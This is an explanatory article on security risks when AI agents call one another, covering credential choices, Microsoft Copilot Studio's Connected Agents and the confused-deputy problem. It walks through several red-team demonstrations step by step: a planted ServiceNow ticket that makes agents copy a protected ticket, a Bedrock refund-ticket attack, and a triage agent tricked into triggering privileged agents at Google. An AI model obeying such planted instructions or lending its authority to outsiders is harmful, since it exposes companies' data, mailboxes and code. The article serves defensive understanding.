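# Security of connections between AI agents: unauthorised access and tool-level authentication

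## How one AI agent calls another, and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which steps to take and calls tools to carry them out. If a customer wants to move a delivery, an ordinary chatbot gives instructions, while an agent looks up the order and changes the date. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition. Its working description, a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user, is similar to the definition given here.

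A company with several specialised agents can connect them so that one hands over the parts of a task that another does better. No single agent then needs every tool and password. But a person who can talk to the first agent may, through it, reach the second agent's data and tools, including some that the company never meant that person to have. This risk depends largely on whose permissions apply when the last agent in the chain uses a tool. They may be those of the person who asked, the employee who built the agent, or the agent itself.

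### The basic terms, at an invented company

Larkfield, an invented seller of kitchen appliances, has three agents. The help agent is on the public website, where anyone can message it without logging in. Customer-service staff use the support agent, which has a tool that sends email. Dana, who manages customer service, built this agent and stored her own login in it, so the email tool runs on her account whoever makes the request. The records agent has a tool that reads and updates customers' files with the login of the person using the agent.

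| Term | Meaning | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function an agent can call to read data or act | The support agent's email function: recipient and text go in, a sent message comes out |
| Orchestrator | The component that decides which agent or tool handles a task | It matches "I lost my manual" to the support agent |
| Maker | The person who builds and configures an agent | Dana, for the support agent |
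| Credential | What a person or program presents to prove an identity | Dana's stored login |
| Token | A string that a login service issues after a sign-in, for use in place of the password | After Dana signs in, the email tool holds a token that the mail service accepts as hers |
| Authentication | Establishing who is making a request | The mail service recognises the token as Dana's |
| Authorisation | Deciding whether that party may do what it asks | Dana may send customer email but may not open the finance director's inbox |
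| Prompt injection | Text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction | A product review contains a hidden order to the agent that summarises reviews |

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, with no firm boundary between them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts them in a web page, document or message that the agent later reads. In the Forum's example, an email agent reads a stranger's email containing hidden instructions, then collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. An injection changes what an agent tries to do, but how far the attempt gets depends on the credentials behind the agent's tools. If those credentials are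 broad enough, an attacker may be able to use an ordinary request instead of an injection.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Larkfield has connected the help agent to the other two. A website visitor writes that she has lost her kettle manual and gives an email address.

1. The message reaches the help agent, which has no idea who she is and no reason to find out.
2. The help agent's orchestrator compares her request with the names and descriptions of the tools and agents it can reach. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, this orchestrator is itself a language model that writes an ordered plan. It chooses largely by how well a name and description match the request, and Microsoft advises makers that "names matter more than anything". The support agent's description mentions sending documents to customers, so the plan sends the task there.
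3. The help agent passes on the task, usually with some of the conversation. Microsoft describes an orchestrator that draws on the last ten turns to fill in missing details and gives the receiving agent the context it needs.
4. The support agent's own orchestrator picks the email tool and fills in the recipient and the text.
5. The tool contacts the mail service and presents Dana's credential. The mail service authenticates Dana, finds that Dana may send email, and sends the message.

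Every check in this chain worked as its designers intended. The mail service correctly recognised Dana's login and applied Dana's permissions, but it could not detect that a stranger on a website had started the request. Step 2 offered no protection either, because matching a request to a description shows which agent suits the task without checking whether this visitor should be allowed to use it. Sending a kettle manual this way is good service, but a visitor could use the same route to send a different text to a different address from Dana's account, unless Larkfield had added another limit.

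If the visitor asks for the delivery address on somebody else's order, the help agent passes the request to the records agent, whose tool needs the login of the person asking. The call fails because she has no staff account. An employee's identical request would use the same connection between the agents, but the employee would have to sign in and would then see whatever files their own account can open.

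### The maker's login, the user's login and the agent's own

Microsoft's documentation describes the choice that Dana faced. A maker who adds a tool in Copilot Studio can attach a personal login to it or require each user to sign in, and Microsoft enables both options by default. The same page warns that maker credentials can lead to "oversharing", since a user may retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Microsoft advises makers to use their own login only for low-risk tools, such as one that finds the support team's phone number for a postal code or fetches a weather forecast. It recommends the user's login for any tool that must restrict data to particular people or act on someone's behalf. By that standard Dana chose badly, because an email tool sends messages under a name that the recipients trust.

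Storing a maker's login isn't always careless, however, because some agents run with no user present to sign in. A scheduled job or a new row in a database starts them. Microsoft warns that these agents fail if an administrator forbids maker credentials, because each tool call then needs a live sign-in. According to Microsoft's FAQ, agents with event triggers currently use only the maker's credentials, and the tools they call in response must do the same. Where people use the agent also matters. Microsoft says user sign-in for tools works in Teams and on a company's own website, but not in a mobile app or on Copilot Studio's demonstration site.

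When an agent uses end-user credentials, its action runs under the identity of the person who asked for it. If a tool needs these credentials, the agent shows a sign-in prompt or uses a session that the person already has open. Some services use on-behalf-of authentication, in which the user can allow or refuse to let the agent connect to the service for them, as Microsoft's *Configure and manage connections* explains. This adds a prompt, and it gives the agent no more access than the user has. If the user has broad access, the agent can still misuse it.

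Larkfield could also give the support agent its own account. *A2A Protocol Security*, from SecureW2, which sells authentication products, distinguishes two ways for one agent to call another. The calling agent may hold a credential for machine-to-machine use, or it may carry a token delegated to it from a human user's session. An account for the agent would be better than Dana's login in one respect, since an administrator could limit it to sending email. But everyone who reached the support agent would still use the same account, and the mail service would receive the agent's name, not the visitor's. The common standards for managing logins fit this situation poorly because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they assume a single authenticated party, either a human or a fixed machine identity. Larkfield's email involves a visitor who asked for it, two agents that acted and a manager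 whose login was used.

### How agents come to be connected

The simplest agent connection is a sharing setting inside one vendor's platform. In Copilot Studio, a maker opens one agent, picks another from a list, and edits the description that tells the first agent when to call the second. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* requires both agents to be in the same environment (an area where a company keeps related apps and data). The second agent must be published and accept connections, and the maker must own it or have it shared with them. Agents accept connections by default, so an owner who wants to keep other agents out has to turn the setting off. The first agent passes on the conversation history with the task unless the maker clears a box. These conditions mostly concern makers, and the first agent's users appear only in a note saying that some authentication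 setups require the maker to share the second agent with them too.

With automatic discovery, agents go into a common pool with their descriptions, and an orchestrator searches the pool when a task arrives, so nobody has to link agents by hand. ServiceNow's business software has a feature of this sort. The help agent's reach can therefore grow when a colleague in another department adds an agent, even if nobody has edited the help agent. Discovery across vendors remains unfinished in late 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the protocol described next, reports that A2A has no standard registry of agents and no formal vocabulary for their skills, so a language model or a company's own routing table must still match tasks to agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) listed registry work on the roadmap in April.

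Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that connects agents from different vendors so they can work together. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In August, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also looks after MCP, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Version 1.0 still appears to be current. The *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) from MuleSoft, an integration company, list it as the version its software supported on 2 November.

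An A2A agent publishes an agent card, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as a document describing the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card normally sits at a fixed, public web address. A calling agent reads the card, obtains any credential it requires, and sends a task. The called agent reports on the task's progress and returns the result. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the called agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory, model or plans. If Larkfield's support agent had a card, other agents could learn from it how to log in to that agent, but they could not learn from the protocol that the email tool behind it runs on Dana's account.

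A2A also lets the companies that use it choose whether an agent calls another with a user's token or its own. Red Hat (2025) describes the protocol as treating agents like standard enterprise applications: the caller first obtains credentials outside the protocol, then sends them in the header of each web request. The A2A Protocol's project page *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* (2025) adds that the messages themselves carry no user or client identity.

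Estimates of how widely companies use A2A depend on what is counted. The Linux Foundation claims more than 150 supporting organisations and built-in support on the main Microsoft, Amazon and Google platforms, and the Agentic AI Foundation cites Huawei, which uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a survey from August, checked every reachable host in its own catalogue and found agent cards at 65 organisations, but a program that follows the specification could read only ten of them. The survey covered public addresses and so missed agents on companies' internal networks, which makes its figures a poor measure of total use. But they suggest that agents still rarely connect on the open web without a prior relationship, and that most connections worth worrying about today are within a company or between known partners.

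The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an agent and its tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has spread much further than A2A. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, which counts copies of the software, not working agents. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date and was still the newest specification on the project's list of releases in late November. One agent may well use both protocols, taking a task from another agent over A2A and calling its own tools over MCP.

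*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into a host, which is the AI application, a client inside it that sends requests, and a server that offers the tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides what a user may do and keeps the full conversation. The server receives only the context it needs, so it cannot search the conversation for who wanted the call. Since July, requests also cannot refer to an earlier session, and each one must state which client is making it. The project's sample request identifies the client by a program's name and version number. If Larkfield's email tool ran on an MCP server, this information could identify the support agent as the caller. The server would need a credential that identified the visitor to determine whom the agent was acting for, but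 it receives Dana's credential instead.

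## When an open connection amounts to a backdoor

A backdoor is a way to use a capability without passing the check that normally protects it. At Larkfield, writing to customers under Dana's name normally requires her login. A website visitor bypasses that check when the help agent passes their request to the support agent's email tool, because the tool uses Dana's login no matter who made the request.

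A backdoor is usually something an attacker planted, such as a hidden account for getting back in later. But a setting can leave the same kind of path open with no attacker involved, and that path exists before anyone misuses it. A company can delete a hidden account without losing anything, whereas closing the open path may disrupt legitimate work that depends on it. In an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the attacker plants an agent that uses a path left open by a default setting.

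### Connected Agents and the support mailbox

Microsoft announced Connected Agents at its Build developer conference in May 2025. The feature lets a maker pick another agent from a list and have their own agent call it. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, the write-up that drew attention to the risks, compares this to a programmer writing code once and calling it wherever it is needed. Similarly, a maker who has got an email tool working well can let other agents use it. Microsoft adds that an agent may start to choose badly once it has more than 30 or 40 tools, so splitting the work between agents can improve results and let separate teams look after their own parts.

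An owner who accepts connections shares the agent's knowledge (the documents and data it consults), its tools and its topics (conversation paths the maker has defined). Accounts differ on how directly a caller can use these. According to Zenity Labs, other agents can invoke the agent or use the parts it exposes. Microsoft describes a connected agent that runs its own orchestrator and decides how to handle the request. If Microsoft is right, the support agent's instructions still apply when a caller tries to use the mailbox. They are a weak barrier because a language model has to interpret them, but an instruction to send only manuals would offer some protection.

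For the demonstration, researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security software for AI agents, built a customer support agent with some knowledge and an email tool, and let its orchestrator decide when to use them. The tool sent messages from the owner's mailbox, because customers expect support email to come from the official address. The researchers published the agent with connections allowed. Then, acting as an attacker with access to the same environment, they built a second agent, added the support agent to it and had it ask the support agent to send emails. The emails went out from the official address. The attack used only the menus that Copilot Studio gives to makers, and required no stolen password or software flaw.

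Zenity Labs lists some likely uses: phishing, false statements in the company's name, or so much spam that other mail systems block the company's domain. The researchers worked on their own set-up, so they showed that the path exists, but not how many companies have the same combination of settings. Microsoft (2026) partly answers that question in a post on ten misconfigurations that its security researchers find in real organisations, including agents that run on the maker's login and agents that let the model choose who receives an email. The post includes no figures for how common the misconfigurations are, and Connected Agents is not on the list.

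### Why the attack depends on the stored login

In the demonstration, the second agent passed a task to the support agent, whose orchestrator chose the email tool. The attacker could send email because that tool used its owner's login; an agent connection doesn't by itself give anyone the right to send email. If the tool had required end-user credentials, the attacker would have had to sign in and could have sent mail only from their own mailbox, which they could already do.

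Microsoft agrees on this part of the problem and, in its post on misconfigurations, calls other people's use of a maker's login "privilege escalation", which means gaining more rights than one was given. The same applies to tools that an agent reaches over MCP if those tools use the maker's login.

Makers can have a good reason to connect a tool through a single login, so it would be unfair to blame all this on carelessness. A support mailbox exists so that messages come from one official address, and a tool that used each employee's own login would send them from many. The mailbox is exposed because the login stays the same whoever asks, so giving the agent its own account would not have stopped the demonstration.

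Some makers may never have chosen the stored login. Microsoft states that Copilot Studio sets tools to end-user credentials by default and warns makers who switch to their own. Yet in the same post, Microsoft attributes some exposures to the maker's login being the default for certain tools. Both statements can be true if the default varies from tool to tool. The warning appears while the maker is designing and publishing the agent, so the maker first sees it before other agents can connect, which is possible only after publication.

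### Who can make the connection

Zenity advises assuming that any agent with the feature switched on "will be accessible to the entire internet anonymously". Microsoft's documentation describes much narrower access, limited to connections within one environment and to makers who own the called agent or have it shared with them.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because Zenity Labs also writes that a person with Editor permission on an agent can connect their own agent to it "by design", which fits Microsoft's condition about sharing. The line about the entire internet is better read as a cautious assumption about who may talk to the calling agent, since an anonymous stranger can't open Copilot Studio and make the connection.

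It is less clear what counts as sharing. Microsoft lets an owner share an agent for chat, without editing rights, with particular people, a security group or everyone in the organisation. The instructions for connecting agents require only that the owner has shared the agent with the maker and don't specify which kind of sharing, whereas Zenity mentions only editors. If sharing for chat is enough, and all of Larkfield may chat with a support agent, then anyone at Larkfield who builds agents in that environment may also connect to it. An agent shared with the whole organisation is the first of the ten misconfigurations in Microsoft's post, so the answer would matter to many companies.

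Even if only editors can connect to an agent, its owner may not know who all the editors are. In Microsoft's *RM569475* (2026), a product roadmap entry about sharing agents between makers, an Editor can view, edit, configure, publish and share an agent. Microsoft had launched these roles by late October 2026 for agents in what it calls the new Copilot harness. Dana could make one colleague an Editor, and that colleague could then give others access.

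### A departing employee, a guest and an anonymous visitor

Suppose Marcus, who helped Dana build the support agent, has resigned but still has editor access. He meets every condition Microsoft lists. He can build an agent in the same environment, connect it to the support agent and have it request whatever emails he likes. Zenity Labs had a similar person in mind for its demonstration, an employee who is about to leave and wants to cause trouble.

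Marcus hardly needs the connection, though. If he can talk to the support agent, he already inherits Dana's permissions, and as an editor he can also rewrite its instructions. A second agent would help him hide what he does, because the support agent's activity page shows nothing when another agent calls it. It may also let him keep access after Larkfield has closed his account. Microsoft warns that agents whose owners have left the organisation might continue to run, so he might be able to message his agent from home if he published it without a sign-in requirement and nobody removed it. Zenity reports no test of this. Microsoft gives the sharing requirement as a condition for making a connection, and it is unclear whether Copilot Studio checks it again afterwards. If it doesn't, the agent Marcus left behind would be a planted backdoor in the traditional sense.

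A guest user is an outsider whom a company has added to its user directory. Zenity Labs describes a guest who gains access to the company's tenant (its own area of Microsoft's cloud) and can then send email from the official address. This description omits several steps. Microsoft says an invited user can enter an environment only after somebody assigns them a licence and a security role. The guest would also need permission to build agents there, and somebody would have to share the support agent with them. A contractor whom Larkfield hired to build agents might have all of this, and would then be in the same position as Marcus, but a supplier invited to one shared project would probably have none of it.

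A customer asked Microsoft how to share a Copilot Studio agent with people outside the company. Microsoft replied that Copilot Studio doesn't support access from one tenant to another. It suggested either setting the agent to "No authentication" or configuring authentication manually, then sending the outsider a link to a web page. With "No authentication", anyone who obtains the link can use the agent, so a company that wanted to admit one supplier may also have admitted anonymous visitors.

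An anonymous visitor can't build or connect agents, so someone inside the company must already have connected a public agent to a private one, as Larkfield did with its help agent and support agent. Whether the visitor's request then gets through depends on how the two agents handle sign-in. Microsoft lists an error, ConnectedAgentAuthMismatch, for when the main agent's authentication doesn't match the connected agent's, but the description doesn't say which combinations cause it. A help agent with no sign-in calling a support agent that requires it looks like an obvious candidate, and if that combination triggers the error, the visitor's request fails. Microsoft also notes that some set-ups require the owner to share the connected agent with the main agent's users, which suggests that Copilot Studio sometimes checks the person as well as the calling agent.

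But Dana may have switched off sign-in for the support agent too, because she assumed only staff know where to find it. The two agents' settings now match, and the visitor may be able to reach her mailbox. In that case, the support agent was private only because outsiders didn't have the link, and the connection in effect gave every visitor to the website a way to reach it. Microsoft acknowledges that an outsider who finds an agent with no sign-in can use the agent's existing access to reach its data and connected tools. Zenity Labs treats anonymous access as a way the attack could get worse, but the attacker in its email demonstration is an insider.

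Copilot Studio limits how far any of these people can go. According to Microsoft, an agent that has its own connected agents can't serve as a connected agent for another. This prevents a request from passing through a long series of agents, although the support mailbox case needed only one connection.

### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

A way around a check may be a service that someone intended to provide. For example, nobody calls an assistant who signs letters for a manager a backdoor. The argument for calling an open connection a backdoor therefore also rests on three premises: the caller gains access they lacked before, the agent's owner did not intend this, and the owner cannot readily notice it.

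Connecting two agents gives new access to people who could previously reach only the calling agent. A visitor to Larkfield's website had no way to talk to an agent meant for staff until somebody connected the two. The claim of new access is weaker when the caller was already a user of the called agent, because the stored login had already given them access. Marcus could use the email tool without a second agent, and the support agent in Zenity's scenario faces customers, who could have asked it directly to send an email.

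The premise that the owner did not intend the access is true of only some owners. Reuse by other people is the feature's stated purpose, and Microsoft (2025) describes one agent making use of another that is "potentially built and managed by another team". In Zenity's demonstration, the owner publishes the support agent and makes sure that others can reuse it, which is hard to call unintended. Elsewhere in the same write-up, however, the setting is on only because Copilot Studio turns it on for new agents, and an owner who never looked at a setting can't be said to have agreed to it. An owner may also intend some reuse but not all of it. Dana might happily let a colleague's agent send support email but be horrified that everyone who can message that agent can do so too.

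The claim that the owner cannot readily notice has the best support, although Zenity Labs, which makes the claim, also sells a product that shows these connections. Its researchers found that Copilot Studio gave the owner of an agent no list of the agents connected to it. The calling agent's activity page did show the calls, so an investigator who could open that agent would find them, but this helps little if the agent belongs to the attacker. Dana might also learn of the emails from replies and delivery failures in her mailbox, but only after the emails had gone out. A separate finding concerns the company's security staff more than the owner. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for about a month in 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes to how agents were shared and how they authenticated users. Microsoft fixed this by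 October 5, but two of the four affected kinds of event were again missing from some logs in March 2026.

The word "backdoor" fits best when a person can reach the agent only through the connection and the tool behind it uses a fixed login. It fits Marcus less well, since the connection mostly hides his use of a power he already had. If the tool uses end-user credentials, an open connection to it is not a backdoor for anyone, because each caller can do only what their own account allows.

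### The vendor's view, the researchers' view and the headlines

Microsoft regards the behaviour as a feature. A spokesperson told ZDNET that switching connections off for everyone would break work that customers rely on, and that administrators can make the choice (*Microsoft and ServiceNow's exploitable agents reveal a growing — and preventable*, 2026). Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, told ZDNET that it "isn't a vulnerability" but called it "an unfortunate mishap that creates risk". He said Zenity was working with Microsoft on a better design.

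A vulnerability is normally a flaw that lets someone make software do what its design forbids, and customers expect the vendor to repair it. Copilot Studio did what Microsoft had designed it to do, so both sides could accept that there was no vulnerability and still disagree about whether the design was good. Because the behaviour is not labelled a vulnerability, customers have no repair to install, and each company has to find its own exposed agents and change their settings.

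Microsoft and Zenity Labs nearly agree on what those companies should do. ZDNET reports that Microsoft advises disabling Connected Agents on any agent that has unauthenticated tools or sensitive knowledge before publishing it. "Unauthenticated" is slightly misleading here, because Dana's email tool does authenticate to the mail service as Dana, but it doesn't require the person making the request to sign in.

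Zenity's own researchers carried out the demonstration, and Bargury told ZDNET that "we did not observe this being exploited in the wild". Some news reports wrongly described it as an attack. *Hackers Exploit Copilot Studio's New Connected Agents Feature to Gain Backdoor Access*, from Cyber Security News, claimed that attackers were already using the feature to get into critical business systems. *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections*, from Digital Watch, likewise reported that researchers were warning of hackers using it. Both outlets also incorrectly wrote that the feature lets agents share tools across environments, whereas Microsoft requires connected Copilot Studio agents to be in the same one. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) has an equally alarming title but correctly describes a proof of concept.

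There is no public evidence that anyone has used the feature in a real attack. Bargury's statement doesn't rule it out, though, because Zenity can report only what it has seen, and an attack that leaves no trace on the called agent's activity page is easy to miss.

Microsoft has since expanded the feature. Its *New and improved* (2026) announced in March that multi-agent systems had left preview and were generally available, and connections over A2A followed in April. The default appears to have stayed the same. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* records no change to it up to May 2026, and in a copy of the connection instructions from April, agents still accept connections unless the owner turns the setting off.

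The changes most relevant to Zenity's demonstration concern the stored login. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio gave August 25, 2026 as the general availability date for a control that blocks maker credentials. The control is off unless an administrator enables it. Microsoft has also been developing a way to stop makers from sharing agents that rely on their own logins. Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026), a roadmap entry published in July, listed general release as planned for September. If it works as described, Copilot Studio would detect a support agent like Dana's when she tried to publish or share it, before Marcus or anyone else could connect to it.

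## How a weak agent gets a stronger one to act for it

If an administrator blocks maker credentials, the support agent can no longer use Dana's login, so strangers can't reach her mailbox through it. But an agent can use authority on behalf of the wrong person even when no maker has stored a login in it. Computer scientists described this problem long before language models existed. They call a program a confused deputy if it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

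### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

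The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system found the licence and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds it hard to say who was to blame. The compiler could have blocked debugging output to its own directory, but somebody with proper access might have wanted the output there. It could have rejected the name of the billing file, but then programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Dana's email tool likewise became dangerous when somebody connected the help agent, although nobody had changed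 the tool.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It had the rights of the user who started it, and its licence also let it write in the directory. The licence was intended for writing statistics and the user's rights for writing debugging output, but the compiler couldn't specify which one the operating system should apply to each file. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two. With the user's rights alone, the compiler could not have opened the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the command didn't extend easily to authority over things other than files.

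Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output instead of typing a name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't get the compiler to write to it just by giving its name.

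### How it differs from theft and from prompt injection

Someone who steals Dana's password can log in as her and read her inbox until she changes it. A visitor who gets the support agent to send an email never sees the password and can do only what the email tool does. Changing the password wouldn't help much, because the visitor could carry on as soon as Dana signed the tool in again. The visitor would also be harder to spot, because their email comes through the same tool as every legitimate one, whereas a thief may log in from an unfamiliar place.

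Prompt injection is one way of confusing a deputy. The user at Tymshare did it without injection, by typing a file name where the compiler expected one. An injection can also succeed without giving anybody new authority. If hidden text in a product review makes Larkfield's summarising agent leave out the complaints, the summary misleads its readers, but the reviewer gains no access to restricted data or tools. The difference matters when a company chooses its defences, because a filter that looks for injected instructions would not catch an ordinary request to send a kettle manual to a particular address.

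### A planted ticket in ServiceNow

AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, demonstrated a second-order prompt injection attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. In this kind of attack, one person stores the injected text as data, and the text takes effect when an agent reads it for someone else.

Now Assist agents can find one another when three conditions are met, and all three are met by default. The language model behind the agents must support discovery, as both models available to customers at the time did. The agents must be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents published to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant. Each agent must also be discoverable, which it becomes when published. When an agent can't finish a task alone, the orchestrator searches only the discoverable agents on that agent's team.

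Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who ran the test, published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises support tickets. The other can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He also created a low-privilege user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, protected ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to find a different agent if it couldn't do so itself.
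2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, and the agent read the description as part of its normal work.
3. The first agent had no tool for updating tickets, so the orchestrator found the records agent on the same team.
4. The records agent opened the protected ticket and copied its contents into the new one.
5. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the contents.

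Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, unless a company configures them otherwise. Here that person was the administrator, so ServiceNow's access rules correctly allowed every step. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and to email data out where outgoing mail was set up.

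The agents in this attack used the end user's authority, as Microsoft recommends for sensitive tools in Copilot Studio. At Larkfield, the same arrangement stops a website visitor who asks the records agent for somebody else's address. But the visitor could instead put the request in a written complaint and wait for an employee to ask an agent to summarise the day's complaints. The records agent would then run on the employee's login, and the lookup would succeed. End-user credentials do not protect against someone who writes text that the agent reads while working for another user.

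Both agents had the administrator's rights. The first was weaker only because it lacked a tool for changing records, so the attacker needed the second agent to update tickets. Discovery gave the first agent access to that tool through the second, which is why AppOmni recommends separate teams for agents with different duties.

AppOmni says the attack works only if the agents' tools run without asking the user to confirm each action. It doesn't list that setting among the three defaults, so a company's exposure depends on how it has set up its tools. The Hacker News, covering the study in November 2025, reported that attackers could exploit default configurations, which is right about discovery but doesn't cover this further condition. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello didn't dispute that the product worked as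 designed, and told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

### A refund ticket on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's injection filter did better against a different attack. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports tests on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents that work in groups. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. In each group, a supervisor agent divides requests among specialised agents. A company can add a router that sends simple requests directly to one of them. The customer sees only a chat window, so an attacker has to find out how the group is set up.

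The researchers worked in four stages. First, they sent a message that would get a different reply if a router handled it. Second, they asked for a detailed description of what each part of the assistant could do. The supervisor had been instructed not to reveal its agents' names, but the researchers could infer each agent's job from the general descriptions it gave. Third, they worded a request so that it would reach a chosen agent unaltered. Finally, they got that agent to act on the request.

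Their target was a teaching example from Amazon, an application for managing energy use. One of its agents advised on solar panels and could open support tickets for problems it couldn't resolve automatically. The researchers got it to open a ticket about an invented fault, with a refund and free credits for the attacker, and the tool's log contained exactly the text they had supplied. In a real business, a clerk might question the ticket, but an automated refund system might pay it.

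Unit 42's attacker was a legitimate user of the chatbot, and the application used Amazon's default prompt templates. The researchers had not enabled Bedrock's guardrails, which filter the agents' inputs and outputs, or a step that checks requests before the agents receive them. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and when they enabled the guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. This result is limited because Unit 42 reports no attempt to reword the attacks to get past the guardrail.

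These two studies tested different kinds of text, so they don't show that Amazon's filter is better than ServiceNow's. Unit 42's messages told the supervisor how to pass them on and not to paraphrase, which would be unusual for a customer with a solar panel. AppOmni's planted ticket told an agent to consult another ticket, which is routine in support work. The second kind of text may well be harder for a filter to recognise.

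### The triage agent in Google's repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report published in August, describes an attack that Pillar Security, an AI security company, found at Google. The attack got past a different kind of defence, a check on who may start an agent. Its target was adk-python, a repository (a store of code and its history) on the developer site GitHub. The repository holds Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. Other developers use the kit to build their own agents, so malicious code that got into the repository could spread to their products.

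When an outsider proposed a change to the code, a triage agent read the proposal, labelled it and commented on it. The repository also had more privileged agents that could review code or follow a maintainer's instructions, but they started only if a project member or another trusted person called for them in a comment. Google had given the triage agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status, which GitHub grants to trusted contributors, so the agent's own comments counted as coming from a trusted person.

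An outsider could start one of the maintainers' agents just by getting the triage agent to post a particular comment. In Lisichkin's tests, the model at first ignored a request hidden in a proposed change. Lisichkin then presented the comment as a routine step under the project's contribution rules, and the triage agent posted it. The maintainers' agent started and followed the outsider's instructions.

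GitHub correctly identified the account that posted the comment as a collaborator's. The check wrongly treated that status as proof that a trusted person wanted the agent to run. The comment had its effect because of the account that posted it, so a review of the triage agent's tools alone would have missed the danger, since commenting is among the least powerful things an agent can do in a repository.

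The maintainers' agent ran with a temporary token that could not change the code but could edit other people's comments and approve or dismiss reviews. An attacker could extract the token because nobody had restricted which commands the agent could run. Lisichkin outlined a slow attack that uses these permissions. The attacker first builds a good reputation with honest contributions and then proposes a change that contains malicious code. After a human has looked at the change and asked for a review, the attacker uses the agent to forge a record of a review that never took place. A maintainer who trusts the record might then merge the code.

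Within days of the discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problems that the public reported, and it posted from the same collaborator account. The other wrote code to fix a problem when a trusted person asked for it in a comment, so the first agent could again start the second. This time an attacker could also run any command, because one of the only two command-line programs Google allowed the code-writing agent to use can launch other programs. The machine it ran on held the collaborator account's long-lived token and a key to Google Cloud. An attacker who copied these could use them directly, without a confused deputy.

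| | Attack on the maintainers' agents | Attack on the code-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Google | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Repair | Google confirmed on 9 July that it had hardened the repository | Lisichkin confirmed on 2 July that the affected automation was gone; Google confirmed the fix on 21 July |
| Google's assessment | No payment, because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change; public credit for the report | Reduced impact, because code goes through a further internal review before it enters Google's codebase; decision on payment still open in August |

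Google's objection to the first report is fair but limited. Lisichkin agrees that human review stops a forged approval from becoming a merge, and credits Google's safeguards with protecting the repository. The second attack didn't need to fool a maintainer to steal the token, but public information doesn't show whether an attacker could have used the token to change the main code. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project set aside for managing GitHub.

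Lisichkin ran the first attack in a replica of the repository, with a personal account in place of Google's. Other people had already carried out the first half of the attack on the live repository by injecting text into its triage agent, and one had made the agent post a harmless marker. No one is reported to have completed the second half there. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, still classes the case as an incident in which harm was "not merely potential". The monitor marks its explanation for this classification as AI-generated, and the published facts don't support it.

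### Whether it was the first case in production

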